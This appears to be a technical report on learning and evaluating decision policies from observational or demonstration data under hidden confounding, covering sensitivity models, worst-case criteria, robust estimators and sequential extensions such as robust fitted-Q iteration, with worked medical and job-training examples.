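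Another version of this belief is that most decisions have no hidden confounding, but an unknown few may have any amount. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) limits the share of confounded cases, and *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives sharp formulas for a model of this type. In the running example, those formulas give 0.54 to 0.675 when the share is 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the upper bound rises to 0.80, the same as with no assumption, because the confounded cases could be exactly the 20 recorded failures. Every other recorded use succeeded, so the unconfounded cases that did not get the action would also have succeeded if they had.

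**Confounding that is moderate on average.** Jin, Ren and Zhou replace the cap with a limit on an f-divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are on average. They take the ratio of nominal to true odds, apply a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is 1, and require the average in each state to be at most ρ. The choice of f determines how heavily large departures from 1 count. With f(t) = t log t, the average is finite in the bell-curve example, even though the ratio is unbounded.

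Zhang and Zhao instead limit the average squared ratio of nominal to true propensity over the whole population, so light confounding in some states can offset heavy confounding in another. In their simulation, this gave a lower bound much closer to the truth than the uniform cap did. However, the states can no longer be treated as separate problems, because the worst case can concentrate most of the allowed confounding in a single state. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) limits R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the recorded variables leave unexplained. Zhang and Zhao note that its bounds are not sharp.

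**A confounder that matters little to the outcome.** The availability of a hospital bed might largely determine who gets treatment while hardly affecting recovery. A cap on the odds would then have to be large, making the range needlessly wide. Pattern-mixture models directly describe the gap between recorded and unseen outcomes. If the unseen success rate is within 0.1 of the recorded 0.60, the overall rate is between 0.55 and 0.65, however strongly the confounder affected the choice. For a success-or-failure outcome, this is the same as an f-divergence limit with f(t) = |t − 1|/2 and ρ = 0.1.

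In the marginal model's worst case, the weight jumps from its largest value to its smallest at the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues offer an optional smoothness condition for analysts who find this jump implausible. It limits how much the effect of confounding on the log-odds can differ between cases with similar states and outcomes.

Some of these limits are also easier to discuss than others. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) favours models with an explicit confounder, because a subject expert can then discuss what the confounder might be. A limit on a divergence is harder to relate to confounders such as bed shortages or motivation, although it may fit the situation better.

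### One optimisation for many limits

Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2024), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, treat caps on the odds and average limits as versions of one problem. The unknown is a function w(y, x, s), the average true weight among recorded cases with reward y, action x and state s. The lower bound on the value of a policy π is the smallest possible average of w · π(x | s) · y under two conditions:

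1. The average of a convex penalty on P(x | s) · w, the ratio of true to nominal weight, stays below a chosen limit.
2. For each action and state, w averages 1 / P(x | s).

A penalty that is zero inside the weight interval and infinite outside it reproduces the marginal model. A smooth penalty gives an f-divergence limit, averaged over the states. The problem is convex, so any mixture of two permitted weight functions is also permitted, and a standard solver can find the global minimum.

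If the state is continuous, the second condition becomes infinitely many conditions. Ishikawa and colleagues replace them with a finite number of weighted averages, chosen by a kernel method, a standard way to approximate flexible functions. With unlimited data, leaving out some conditions can lower the bound but cannot make it invalid. Dorn and Guo's estimator is a special case that uses the quantile. The framework also covers continuous actions such as drug doses, where the weights cannot be normalised separately for each action.

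Ishikawa and colleagues leave open whether the minimum is sharp for general policies, more than two actions or other penalties, since a permitted weight function might not correspond to any real environment. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, have since given a closed form for the marginal model with any finite number of actions. They average the sharp bounds for each action in each state, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For a policy that mixes actions, the result is sharp if a single environment can be the worst for all of those actions.

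## Choosing the policy with the best worst case

When the bounds on two policies overlap, the learner needs a rule for choosing between them, and reasonable rules lead to different choices. The robust learning methods for single decisions also need recorded rewards, so they apply to demonstrations only if the data include each case's outcome.

### Three decision criteria

Suppose a hospital can use treatment A, B or C, and currently uses C. The data and a sensitivity model limit each treatment's success rate to a range, and any combination of rates within those ranges is possible.

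| Treatment | Success rate | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Worst-case improvement over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| C (current) | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 |

The worst-case value is the bottom of the range. Regret is how far a treatment's success rate falls below that of the best treatment in the same environment. A's regret is largest when A cures 40 per cent and B cures 90. The worst-case improvement is the smallest gain, or the largest loss, that could result from switching from C. A hospital that maximises worst-case value picks A, one that minimises worst-case regret picks B, and one that maximises worst-case improvement stays with C.

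The criterion ignores how much better than its worst case a policy might do. It ranks B below A because B's worst-case value is 0.10 lower, although B might cure nearly twice as many patients as A. It also replaces C with A, although A's cure rate might be 20 percentage points lower than C's. Jin and colleagues make the related objection that comparing two worst-case values gives no information about the size of the treatment effect.

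The economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye developed the regret criterion for treatment choice. Its weakness is that the ranking of two treatments can depend on whether a third is available. Without B, the worst-case regret would be 0.20 for A and 0.15 for C, so C would rank above A. With B, A ranks above C, although the hospital has learned nothing new about either.

Worst-case improvement depends on the hospital's current treatment. The criterion would keep whichever of A and B the hospital already uses, so two hospitals with identical data could go on giving different treatments indefinitely. Keeping the current treatment is acceptable if evidence outside the data supports it, but hard to defend if the hospital adopted it arbitrarily.

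For two actions, Jin and colleagues derive the best policy under each criterion when the learner can treat each recorded state separately. Let the effect of switching from action 0 to action 1 in a state lie between τ⁻ and τ⁺.

- To maximise worst-case value, choose the action with the higher floor.
- To maximise worst-case improvement, choose action 1 if τ⁻ is above zero and action 0 if τ⁺ is below zero. Otherwise do whatever the baseline does.
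- To minimise worst-case regret, follow the same rule when the sign of the effect is certain. Otherwise choose action 1 with probability τ⁺ / (τ⁺ − τ⁻).

With only B and C available, the effect of B relative to C lies between −0.30 and 0.55. The regret rule gives B to 65 per cent of patients (0.55 / 0.85), which lowers worst-case regret to 0.19, from 0.30 when everyone gets B. A clinic that refuses to treat identical patients differently should give everyone B, because the midpoint of the range is positive.

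Maximising worst-case value and maximising worst-case improvement are not equivalent, as the table shows, and Jin and colleagues point out that the two can differ whenever Γ is above 1. Hess and colleagues describe them as equivalent, which is true for the bound they use, the candidate's worst value minus the baseline's best. This bound subtracts the same number from every candidate, so it ranks them in the same order as worst-case value does. However, it is looser than necessary, since it would put the improvement of C over itself, which is zero, as low as 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25.

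### Kallus and Zhou's method

Kallus and Zhou introduced the first of these learning methods in a 2018 paper, with a journal version in 2021. Their method is built around worst-case improvement over a fixed baseline π₀, usually the standard of care or treating nobody. They call the difference from this baseline "regret", although it isn't measured against the best policy. They also use losses where this report uses rewards, which only reverses the signs.

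The method estimates the improvement of a policy π over π₀ by importance weighting. For each action x, it computes

Σ Wᵢ [π(x | sᵢ) − π₀(x | sᵢ)] yᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

over the recorded cases that got x, and adds up the results. An adversary sets each weight Wᵢ within the interval that the marginal sensitivity model allows, so as to make the estimate as low as possible, and the learner looks for the policy that does best against this adversary.

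If both policies take the recorded action with the same probability, the term in brackets is zero and the case contributes nothing. Confounding therefore matters only where the new policy differs from the baseline.

The adversary's problem looks hard, because the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. A standard change of variables turns it into a linear program, and Kallus and Zhou prove that its solution has a simple form. Sort the cases by their term, the bracket times the reward. Every case below some cutoff gets its largest allowed weight, and every case above it gets its smallest. For example, suppose five cases have terms 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each weight can be anything from 1.5 to 3:

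| Cases given the largest weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 3.00 |
| lowest one | 2.67 |
| lowest two | 2.57 |
| lowest three | 2.63 |
| lowest four | 2.78 |
| all five | 3.00 |

The average falls and then rises, so a search can stop as soon as it turns upwards. Here the worst case is 2.57.

In the earlier example with two actions, 30 of 50 cases succeeded under the first and 10 of 50 under the second. If the baseline policy always takes the second action and the candidate always takes the first, then at Γ = 2 the adversary lowers the first action's success rate to 0.43 and raises the second's to 0.33, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.095. The sharp bound for the same data was higher, at 0.15, because its weights must add up to the number of cases.

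To find a good policy, Kallus and Zhou alternate between the adversary and the learner:

1. Start with a logistic policy, which turns a weighted sum of the recorded variables into a probability of treatment.
2. Compute the terms for the current policy, sort them and find the worst weights.
3. Hold those weights fixed and adjust the policy's parameters by a small step that raises the estimated improvement.
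4. Go back to step 2 with a smaller step size. After a set number of rounds, average the parameters.

This is a subgradient method. It solves the adversary's problem exactly in every round, but the learner's problem can have several local optima. Kallus and Zhou therefore restart from 15 random points and keep the best result. If that result has a negative worst-case improvement, they return the baseline. They also give a mixed-integer program that finds the best decision tree of a fixed depth. If the weights also have a budget, a general linear-programming solver replaces the sorting.

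### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Their main theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy could be than its estimate suggests. With two actions and probability at least 1 − δ,

true improvement ≥ estimated worst-case improvement − (1/ν)(BK + 3) √(2 log(20/δ) / n)

where n is the number of records, B is the largest possible size of a reward, ν is the lowest true propensity and K grows with the flexibility of the class of policies. The theorem assumes that Γ is large enough to cover the true weights.

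The baseline's improvement over itself is zero under any weights. If the baseline belongs to the class of policies, the best policy in the class therefore has an estimated worst-case improvement of at least zero. The learned policy is then no worse than the baseline, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More data reduce this error even though they don't reduce the confounding. If the estimate is well above zero, the learner can also conclude that the learned policy is better than the baseline, even though it hasn't identified the effect of any action.

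For realistic sample sizes, the error term is too large to guarantee much. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the lowest propensity is 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error would be about 104/√n even if K were zero. That is 7.3 for 200 records, which is uninformative because the values of two policies can differ by at most 2, and 0.47 for about 48,000 records. The real error is probably much smaller, since constants in theorems of this kind are usually far from tight, but this can't be proved from the theorem.

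The condition on ν also excludes experts who always act on what they see. In the two-armed example, the expert never plays arm 1 when it would fail, so ν is zero and the theorem does not apply.

A second theorem shows that, as n grows, the learned policy's worst-case improvement approaches the best achievable in the policy class, given the allowed weights. This is harder to prove because the adversary can choose from a very large set of weight functions. The sorting result makes the proof possible because it shows that only weights that change in one direction along the sorted terms matter. When the nominal propensities are estimated, their errors add directly to the bound.

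### The simulation and the hormone-therapy study

Kallus and Zhou first tested the method on simulated data with five recorded variables, 200 cases per dataset and 50 repetitions. The hidden variable was whether treatment would help the patient. It multiplied the odds of treatment by 1.5 for patients who would benefit and divided them by 1.5 for the rest, so the true Γ was 1.5. The baseline was to treat nobody.

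Kallus and Zhou compared their policies with ordinary importance weighting and with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates each patient's treatment effect. Both methods assume no hidden confounding, and both did worse. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't tabulate them. Every simulated propensity is exactly at one end of the interval that the sensitivity model allows, so the test favours a method designed for those extremes. A similar test with three treatments gave noisier results, which they attribute to the larger number of parameters.

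The second test used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. The trial stopped early because the therapy increased the disease. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better, habits that were missing from the records.

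Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 observational records, in which the confounding was real, and evaluated them on 13,594 trial participants. For the outcome, they used real systolic blood pressure but subtracted an invented bonus for every treated woman to represent other benefits, such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They repeated the study with bonuses from 0.5 to 1.5.

The table gives the improvement over treating nobody, estimated from the trial, for four of the bonuses. A negative number means the policy did harm.

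| Bonus | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.13 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.25 | Γ = 1.35 | Γ = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | −0.86 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 |

The first column comes close to assuming no hidden confounding, and for the three smaller bonuses it shows the harm that the method is meant to prevent. With a bonus of 0.57, a slightly larger Γ makes the method treat nobody. With bonuses of 0.79 and 0.93, the method finds a real improvement, but only when Γ is close to 1.2. In that range, the robust policies tended to treat younger women, which agrees with clinical guidance that the therapy's risks outweigh its benefits for older women.

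The last row is less reassuring because the robust policy did worse than treating nobody at Γ = 1.25 and 1.35, which it should avoid. Kallus and Zhou describe large bonuses as a regime where caution means missing out on benefits, but that alone would not make the policy worse than treating nobody. The true confounding may have exceeded those values of Γ. The women in the trial may also have differed from those in the observational study, whereas the theorem assumes a single population.

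Chance is another possible explanation, and the published table has no standard errors with which to rule it out. If the pressures are in millimetres of mercury and have the usual standard deviation of 15 to 20 between women, a comparison of the two halves of the trial has a standard error of about 0.3. Most of the gains and losses in the table would then be within two standard errors of zero. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about how much the method helps, though it illustrates well how the method behaves.

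### Closed-form worst cases

The alternating search is necessary because the adversary's weights depend on the policy. The closed form that Hess and colleagues derived lets the learner calculate the floor for each action in each state before considering any policy. This removes the adversary from the problem, and finding the best policy becomes a standard problem of assigning cases to the action with the best score. Once Jin and colleagues have computed the scores, they can use an existing software package for decision trees.

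Ishikawa and colleagues were the first to prove that a learner using the sharp bound approaches the best policy in its class as data accumulate. Their proof covers any class of limited flexibility but assumes the nominal propensities are known.

Jin et al. and Hess et al. focus on errors in estimating the floors. A floor depends on the nominal propensity, a quantile of the rewards, and the average reward on either side of that quantile, all of which must be estimated with machine learning. Inserting these estimates directly into the formula carries their errors into the result. Both groups add correction terms that cancel the errors to first order, leaving roughly a product of two errors. Estimates that are off by 0.1 then shift the result by about 0.01, which is comparable to the sampling error with 10,000 records. The corrected scores are called doubly robust, and the estimators are efficient,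 meaning that no comparable estimator has lower variance in large samples. To keep the same records from influencing a score twice, Jin et al. fit the models on one part of the data and compute the scores on another, rotating through all the parts.

Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy's expected shortfall from the best worst case in its class is at most proportional to √(v/n), where v measures the flexibility of the class. A linear rule with d inputs has v = d + 1, so doubling the number of inputs requires roughly twice as much data for the same guarantee. Unlike in Kallus and Zhou's bound, errors in the propensities add no separate term if they shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

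Hess and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all policies in the class at once, for any finite number of actions. With high probability, no policy's true value is worse than its estimated worst case by more than an error that shrinks as n grows. They conclude that optimising the worst case also optimises the true value, but this doesn't follow. In the hospital example, A has the best worst case, but B may still be the best treatment.

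### Experiments with the new estimators

Hess and colleagues simulated a choice between two treatments with increasing confounding, and gave the robust methods the true Γ. The table shows the average gain over treating at random across ten runs, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

| Method | True Γ = 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, confounding ignored | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
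| Doubly robust, confounding ignored | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sorted worst-case weights | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Closed-form worst case | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The third row shows Kallus and Zhou's method. The outcomes of the two treatments do not depend on Γ in this simulation, so the best possible policy has the same gain in every column, about 1.41 according to the published formulas. When confounding is mild, the methods that ignore it come closest to that gain, and robustness reduces the gain slightly. At Γ = 6 the methods that ignore confounding gain almost nothing, while the closed-form method still achieves more than 60 per cent of the best possible gain. At Γ = 16 it achieves about a fifth.

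They also fixed the true Γ at 7 and ran the methods with assumed values from 1 to 100. The closed-form method kept outperforming the doubly robust one even at 100, where the bounds are nearly the no-assumption bounds. Kallus and Zhou's method improved as its assumed Γ approached 7 from below, then quickly got worse.

Hess and colleagues ran a test on real outcomes from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They created confounding by discarding 60 per cent of the untreated patients with high diastolic pressure and 60 per cent of the aspirin patients with low pressure, then deleting the pressure readings. The closed-form method found the policy with the longest estimated survival, and did best at Γ = 24, which is puzzlingly high. If the four treatments were equally common, discarding those patients changed the odds of any treatment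 by a factor of at most about three, so Γ = 3 should have been enough. Something other than correctly allowing for confounding probably contributed to the result.

Jin and colleagues compared the criteria in a simulation with 2,000 cases, 100 repetitions and a true Γ of about 4.5. A doubly robust method that ignored confounding treated 95 per cent of people, although by the simulation's formulas treatment helped only about 59 per cent. As the assumed Γ rose, all the robust methods treated fewer people, and the number fell most steeply for Kallus and Zhou's method. The policy chosen for worst-case improvement had the higher true value when the assumed Γ was below the true one, and the policy chosen for worst-case value did better when it was above. Jin and colleagues call the two criteria complementary, but nothing in the theory requires the better criterion to change at the true Γ, and in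 another simulation it could change elsewhere.

They then studied 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme. Officials had assigned eligibility at random, but about 23 per cent of applicants did not follow their assignment, so motivation and circumstances confounded actual participation. The outcome was 30 months of earnings, minus the $1,216 cost of training. If there is no confounding, the best simple rule is to train almost everyone. At Γ = 2, the rule with the best worst-case value is to train people with at least 10.5 years of education who previously earned less than $35,144. At Γ = 2.5, the best worst-case rule is to train only about 4.6 per cent of applicants. Jin and colleagues' calibration pointed to Γ = 4.5 for this criterion, so the rule they present as useful assumes much less confounding than they consider plausible.

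In a second application, each rule assigned 3,826 children to Head Start (a US preschool programme for poor families), another preschool or no preschool, with the aim of raising vocabulary scores. The rule that ignored confounding assigned no children to Head Start. At Γ = 1.5 and above, the rule with the best worst-case value assigned between 5 and 8 per cent of the children to it, all from lower-income families whose mothers had low test scores. Jin and colleagues see this as consistent with the programme's mission. That consistency does not show that the rule would raise scores, and neither application checks the chosen policies against outcomes.

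### When the method returns the baseline

Critics of Kallus and Zhou's method most often complain that it ends up recommending the baseline. Jin et al. and Ishikawa et al. attribute this to the loose bound, and the two-action example supports them. At Γ = 2.5, the normalised weights no longer guarantee that the first action is better than the second, while the sharp bound guarantees this for any Γ below 3.

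Hess and colleagues add a statistical explanation. A single cutoff determines the weights of all the cases that received a given action, so noise in a few estimated propensities can move the cutoff and change every one of those weights. In a simulation, as they increased the number of treatments, which makes propensities harder to estimate, Kallus and Zhou's method gradually returned to the baseline even though it used the correct Γ.

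On IHDP, a partly simulated dataset about infant health, it gained only 0.02 over random treatment at Γ = 1, compared with 0.32 for ordinary weighting and 2.19 for the doubly robust method. The estimator or its training must be responsible, rather than caution about confounding, because the adversary has no freedom at Γ = 1.

Neither explanation fully accounts for this, because the criterion itself favours the baseline. Jin and colleagues' policy for worst-case improvement uses sharp bounds and doubly robust scores, but in the job-training study it still trains almost nobody once Γ reaches 1.5. The lower bound on the effect is then below zero for nearly every applicant, so the rule requires keeping the baseline.

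Kallus and Zhou would say that this is the intended behaviour. They designed the method for settings where a new treatment may be toxic and a hospital should not adopt it without strong evidence. If the data cannot rule out harm, the method should return the standard of care, and a method that always recommended a change would be useless as a safeguard. This reply is convincing when there is good reason to keep the baseline, but it is much weaker for the comparisons by Hess and colleagues, where the baseline was random treatment, which no hospital would want to protect. The gap between the methods in those comparisons is partly due to the choice of criterion, so it overstates the advantage of the new estimator.

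With expert demonstrations, a better baseline is to let the expert carry on. If the record includes rewards, the expert's value is the average recorded reward, so it is a known number rather than a range. Subtracting it from every policy's worst-case value does not change their ranking, so the policy with the best worst-case value also has the best worst-case improvement over the expert. In the two-action example, the expert succeeds in 40 per cent of cases. At Γ = 2, always taking the first action succeeds in at least 45 per cent, so it is a safe replacement for the expert, as it is for any Γ below 3.

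Jin and colleagues give the job-training applicants the same option by adding "let people choose for themselves" to the list of actions. At Γ = 1.5 their value-maximising policy lets 98.5 per cent of applicants choose, and in the Head Start data it lets 91 per cent of families choose. People who decide for themselves can act on information that is missing from the record, and a rule that overrides them loses that information. An automated system can use this option only if the expert is still available.

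## Confounding across a sequence of decisions

A little confounding in each decision can add up to a large error over an episode. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a hidden bit U that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and stays fixed for T decisions. The expert takes action 1 with probability √Γ / (1 + √Γ) when U is 1, and with probability 1 / (1 + √Γ) when U is 0. The episode succeeds exactly when U is 1. The actions have no effect, so every policy succeeds half the time.

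At Γ = 1.5 the two probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent. With a single decision, 55 per cent of the episodes with action 1 are successes, which is close to the true rate of 50 per cent. With ten decisions, the only evidence about "always take action 1" comes from episodes in which the expert chose it all ten times. Such an episode is Γ^(T/2) times as likely when U is 1 as when U is 0. Since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, successes outnumber failures by 7.6 to 1 in these episodes, and the policy's apparent success rate is 88 per cent, although its true rate is still 50. With twenty decisions the apparent rate is 98 per cent. Importance weighting gives the same estimates, because it weights all of these episodes equally.

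In general, Rosenbaum's model lets the probability of a sequence of T actions differ between two values of the hidden variable by a factor of up to Γ^T. For ten decisions at Γ = 1.5, that factor is about 58, so a tight limit on confounding at each decision hardly limits it over the whole sequence. Useful bounds need a further assumption about when the confounding happens or how the hidden variable changes over time.

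### One confounded decision

Sometimes hidden information affects only one decision, and the analyst knows which. For example, undiagnosed heart failure that is missing from the record can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first dose of antibiotics. After that, a trained team mostly follows protocols based on recorded vital signs. The analyst can then use ordinary importance weighting for the later decisions, and needs to cap the influence of hidden information only for the first.

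The naive bound divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. In the 60 per cent example, this gives 0.60 / 2 = 0.30 at Γ = 2, no better than the no-assumption bound. The bound applies the worst weight to every case, including those in which the expert took the action anyway.

Namkoong and colleagues derive a better bound by correcting only the cases in which the expert did something else. Their unseen returns may follow a different distribution from the recorded ones, but the ratio between the two distributions can vary by at most a factor of Γ from one outcome to another. The worst distribution therefore gives low returns Γ times the weight of high ones. Its mean is the number κ that minimises

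average of (Z − κ)² · (Γ if Z is below κ, otherwise 1)

where Z is the recorded return after importance weighting for the later steps. This is least squares with overestimates counting Γ times as much as underestimates. In the example, κ = 0.6 / (0.6 + 2 · 0.4) = 0.43. Averaging it with the recorded half's 0.60 gives 0.514, the same as Rosenbaum's bound for a single decision.

Any regression method can fit κ as a function of the history up to the confounded decision. One regression per action is enough, because each one bounds the average return under the policy's later behaviour. With eight actions and five decisions, bounding every possible sequence of actions separately would take 32,768 regressions instead of 8.

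The first test used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. An episode lasts up to five steps and scores 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The two policies compared differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the first step. The simulated doctors tended to give antibiotics to patients whom a hidden variable made more likely to improve, so the data exaggerated the benefit. With a true Γ of 2, the regression bounds still showed that antibiotics were better, while the naive bounds overlapped. The design sensitivity is the Γ at which the bounds no longer separate the two policies. With a true Γ of 5, it was 5.6 for the regression bounds and 1.75 for the naive ones.

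Part of that 5.6 comes from the confounding, because the hidden variable widened the recorded gap between the policies, and a wider gap takes a larger Γ to explain away. A high design sensitivity therefore does not show that the data contain little confounding.

The second test simulated children with autism who speak very little. The children started at random with either language therapy or a speech-generating device. At week 12, clinicians added a device for some of the children in therapy, favouring those they expected to benefit. Namkoong and colleagues compared an adaptive policy, which adds the device for slow responders, with one that uses the device throughout and whose estimate is free of confounding. In one version, the adaptive policy was worse, but ordinary evaluation wrongly ranked it first when the true Γ was 2, while the lower bound was inconclusive. In another version, the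 adaptive policy was better, and the lower bound confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. Without confounding in the data, the design sensitivity was 2.78 for the lower bound and 1.32 for the naive bound.

The approach suits short episodes. Beyond about ten steps, importance weighting fails because too few recorded episodes resemble those the new policy would produce. Even a few confounded decisions would make the problem much harder, because the worst case would then involve products of unknown ratios and the optimisation would no longer be convex. An analyst who does not know which step is vulnerable to confounding can at least check each in turn. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to each stage of a patient's follow-up. The E-value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away an effect.

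### Memoryless confounders

Another way to limit the damage from confounding is to allow it at every step but require the hidden variable to be memoryless. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2021) gives the example of a central bank reacting to oil-price shocks from events such as an earthquake in an oil field. An earthquake this quarter does not make one more likely in the next. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) relaxes the assumption slightly by letting the hidden variable's distribution depend on the current recorded state.

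Memorylessness turns the problem into a Markov decision process with uncertain transitions:

1. A policy that cannot see u experiences the average transition probabilities T(s, x, s′) = Σᵤ P(u | s) T(s, x, s′ | u). Since u is fresh at each step, these depend only on the current state and action, so the policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. The record shows only the cases where the expert took x, and hidden values that favour x are too common among them. The recorded frequency is T̃(s, x, s′) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · [P(x | s, u) / P(x | s)] · T(s, x, s′ | u).
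3. Giving each recorded case the weight w = P(x | s) / P(x | s, u) would remove the distortion. The analyst does not know w, but the marginal sensitivity model puts it between α = P(x | s) + (1 − P(x | s)) / Γ and β = P(x | s) + Γ (1 − P(x | s)). The weights must also average 1 for each state and action.
4. Each true transition probability therefore lies between α T̃ and β T̃, and the probabilities for each state and action add up to one.

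Suppose 90 per cent of patients who get a treatment survive each step, and doctors give it half the time. At Γ = 2, α is 0.75 and β is 1.5. The true risk of death per step is at most 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, so at least 85 per cent of patients survive each step if they are always treated. Over ten steps, survival is at least 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if the recorded rate is correct and 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.46 in the most favourable case. With no cap on the confounding, only 45 per cent of treated patients might survive each step, and almost none would be alive after ten.

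For longer problems, the robust Bellman operator calculates the worst case one step at a time:

Q̲(s, x) = min over w of the recorded average of w · [ y + γ V̲(s′) ]

V̲(s) = Σₓ π(x | s) Q̲(s, x)

The weights w obey the limits in step 3. Replacing the sum in the second line with the maximum over x finds the best worst-case policy instead of evaluating a given one.

The minimum has the same closed form as for a single decision. Call y + γ V̲(s′) the target. Then

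Q̲(s, x) = α · mean target + (1 − α) · mean of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of targets

In the survival example, the lowest third of outcomes contains all the deaths, so 70 per cent of that third survive, which gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85.

As Γ grows, α falls towards P(x | s) and the tail shrinks to the worst recorded target. This resembles Zhang and Bareinboim's causal Bellman equation, except that in their equation an unseen action might lead to any state, while under any finite Γ it can lead only to states recorded after that action. The dead end that earlier cut a guaranteed value from 3 to 0.55 would therefore have no effect here. This makes the bounds much more useful, but a finite cap also rules out accidents that the expert always avoided.

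The bounds still widen as episodes get longer. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) construct pairs of environments that produce identical records, even though the same policy's value differs between them by an amount proportional to the number of steps, with Γ only slightly above 1. Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyze a system in which the next state equals θ times the current one plus noise. For long episodes, their upper limit on the gap between the ordinary estimate and the worst case grows in proportion to the number of steps if θ is between −1 and 1, with the square of that number if θ = 1, and exponentially if θ is above 1. The limit grows only with the logarithm of Γ, so a long horizon can raise it more than a large Γ.

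### Treating each state and action separately

The robust Bellman operator finds the worst weights for each state and action separately. This is possible when the set of transition functions is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others. The analyst can then solve the problem as a series of small ones, starting with the last step and working backwards, treating the values already found as fixed. If the choices were linked, the adversary might have to accept a better outcome in one state to cause a worse one in another, and finding the worst combination is NP-hard in general.

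The choices for different actions in the same state are linked, because the expert's true propensities must add up to one for every hidden value. With two actions, the bound is still tight because both worst cases can occur in the same environment. For example, if each action has a nominal propensity of 0.5 and Γ = 2, the true propensities range from 1/3 to 2/3, and whenever one action is at the top of its range, the other is at the bottom.

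With three equally common actions, each true propensity can range from 0.2 to 0.5. When outcomes are finely graded, an action's worst case requires its propensity to be either 0.2 or 0.5 for every hidden value. The three propensities must sum to 1, but three numbers that are each 0.2 or 0.5 can sum only to 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. So no environment is the worst for all three actions at once, and the bound on a policy that mixes them is valid but lower than necessary. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state avoids this problem in that state, because only that action's worst case matters.

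Bruns-Smith keeps the propensities for each state linked, and the problem can still be solved efficiently. This version also lets a designer add a second cap, Δ, on how far the hidden variable can move the odds of each transition. In four small test tasks, the bound from Γ alone guaranteed that a new policy beat the recorded one up to Γ = 6 in one task and up to values below 3 in the others. With Δ = 2 added, the guarantee held in three of the four tasks for every Γ tested, up to 10. These tighter bounds also assume that the hidden variable has only two, equally likely values, and this assumption needs its own justification.

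Kausik and colleagues link the steps differently. They assume the environment follows the same rules at every step, so the adversary must choose one transition function and keep it. Their bound is never looser than one that lets the adversary choose again at each step, and it was tighter in some of their grid experiments, but computing it requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem.

### Robust fitted-Q iteration

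Small tasks allow a separate calculation for every state and action, but patient records with dozens of continuous measurements do not. Fitted-Q iteration is a standard method for such data. It works backwards from the last step, using regression to predict the reward plus the best estimated value of the next state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou make it robust:

1. Estimate the nominal propensities and calculate α for each recorded case.
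2. At the current step, calculate each case's target: its reward plus the highest worst-case value available from the next state.
3. Fit a regression for the quantile that cuts off the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of targets, given the state and action.
4. Replace each target with α times itself plus 1 − α times a term for the tail average.
5. Regress the new targets on the state and action to get Q̲, choose the action with the highest value in each state, and move back one step.

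The tail term in step 4 is the same as for a single decision, Z − (Γ + 1) · max(Z − target, 0), where Z is the estimated cutoff. A small error in Z changes the term's average only to second order. Using the tail average directly would pass the error on in full and repeat it at every step.

If the designer can write the reward as a function of recorded states and actions, the method can run on demonstrations without recorded rewards, unlike most of the robust methods for single decisions.

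Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested the algorithm on simulated four-step problems whose true worst case they could calculate. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated value with 25 state variables and 5,000 observations, and the share of wrong actions in a harder version with 100 variables and 600 observations.

| Γ | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | Wrong actions, uncorrected | Wrong actions, corrected |
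|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 31% | 28% |
| 5.25 | 10.87 | 0.56 | 43% | 31% |
| 8.5 | 50.72 | 0.71 | 45% | 31% |
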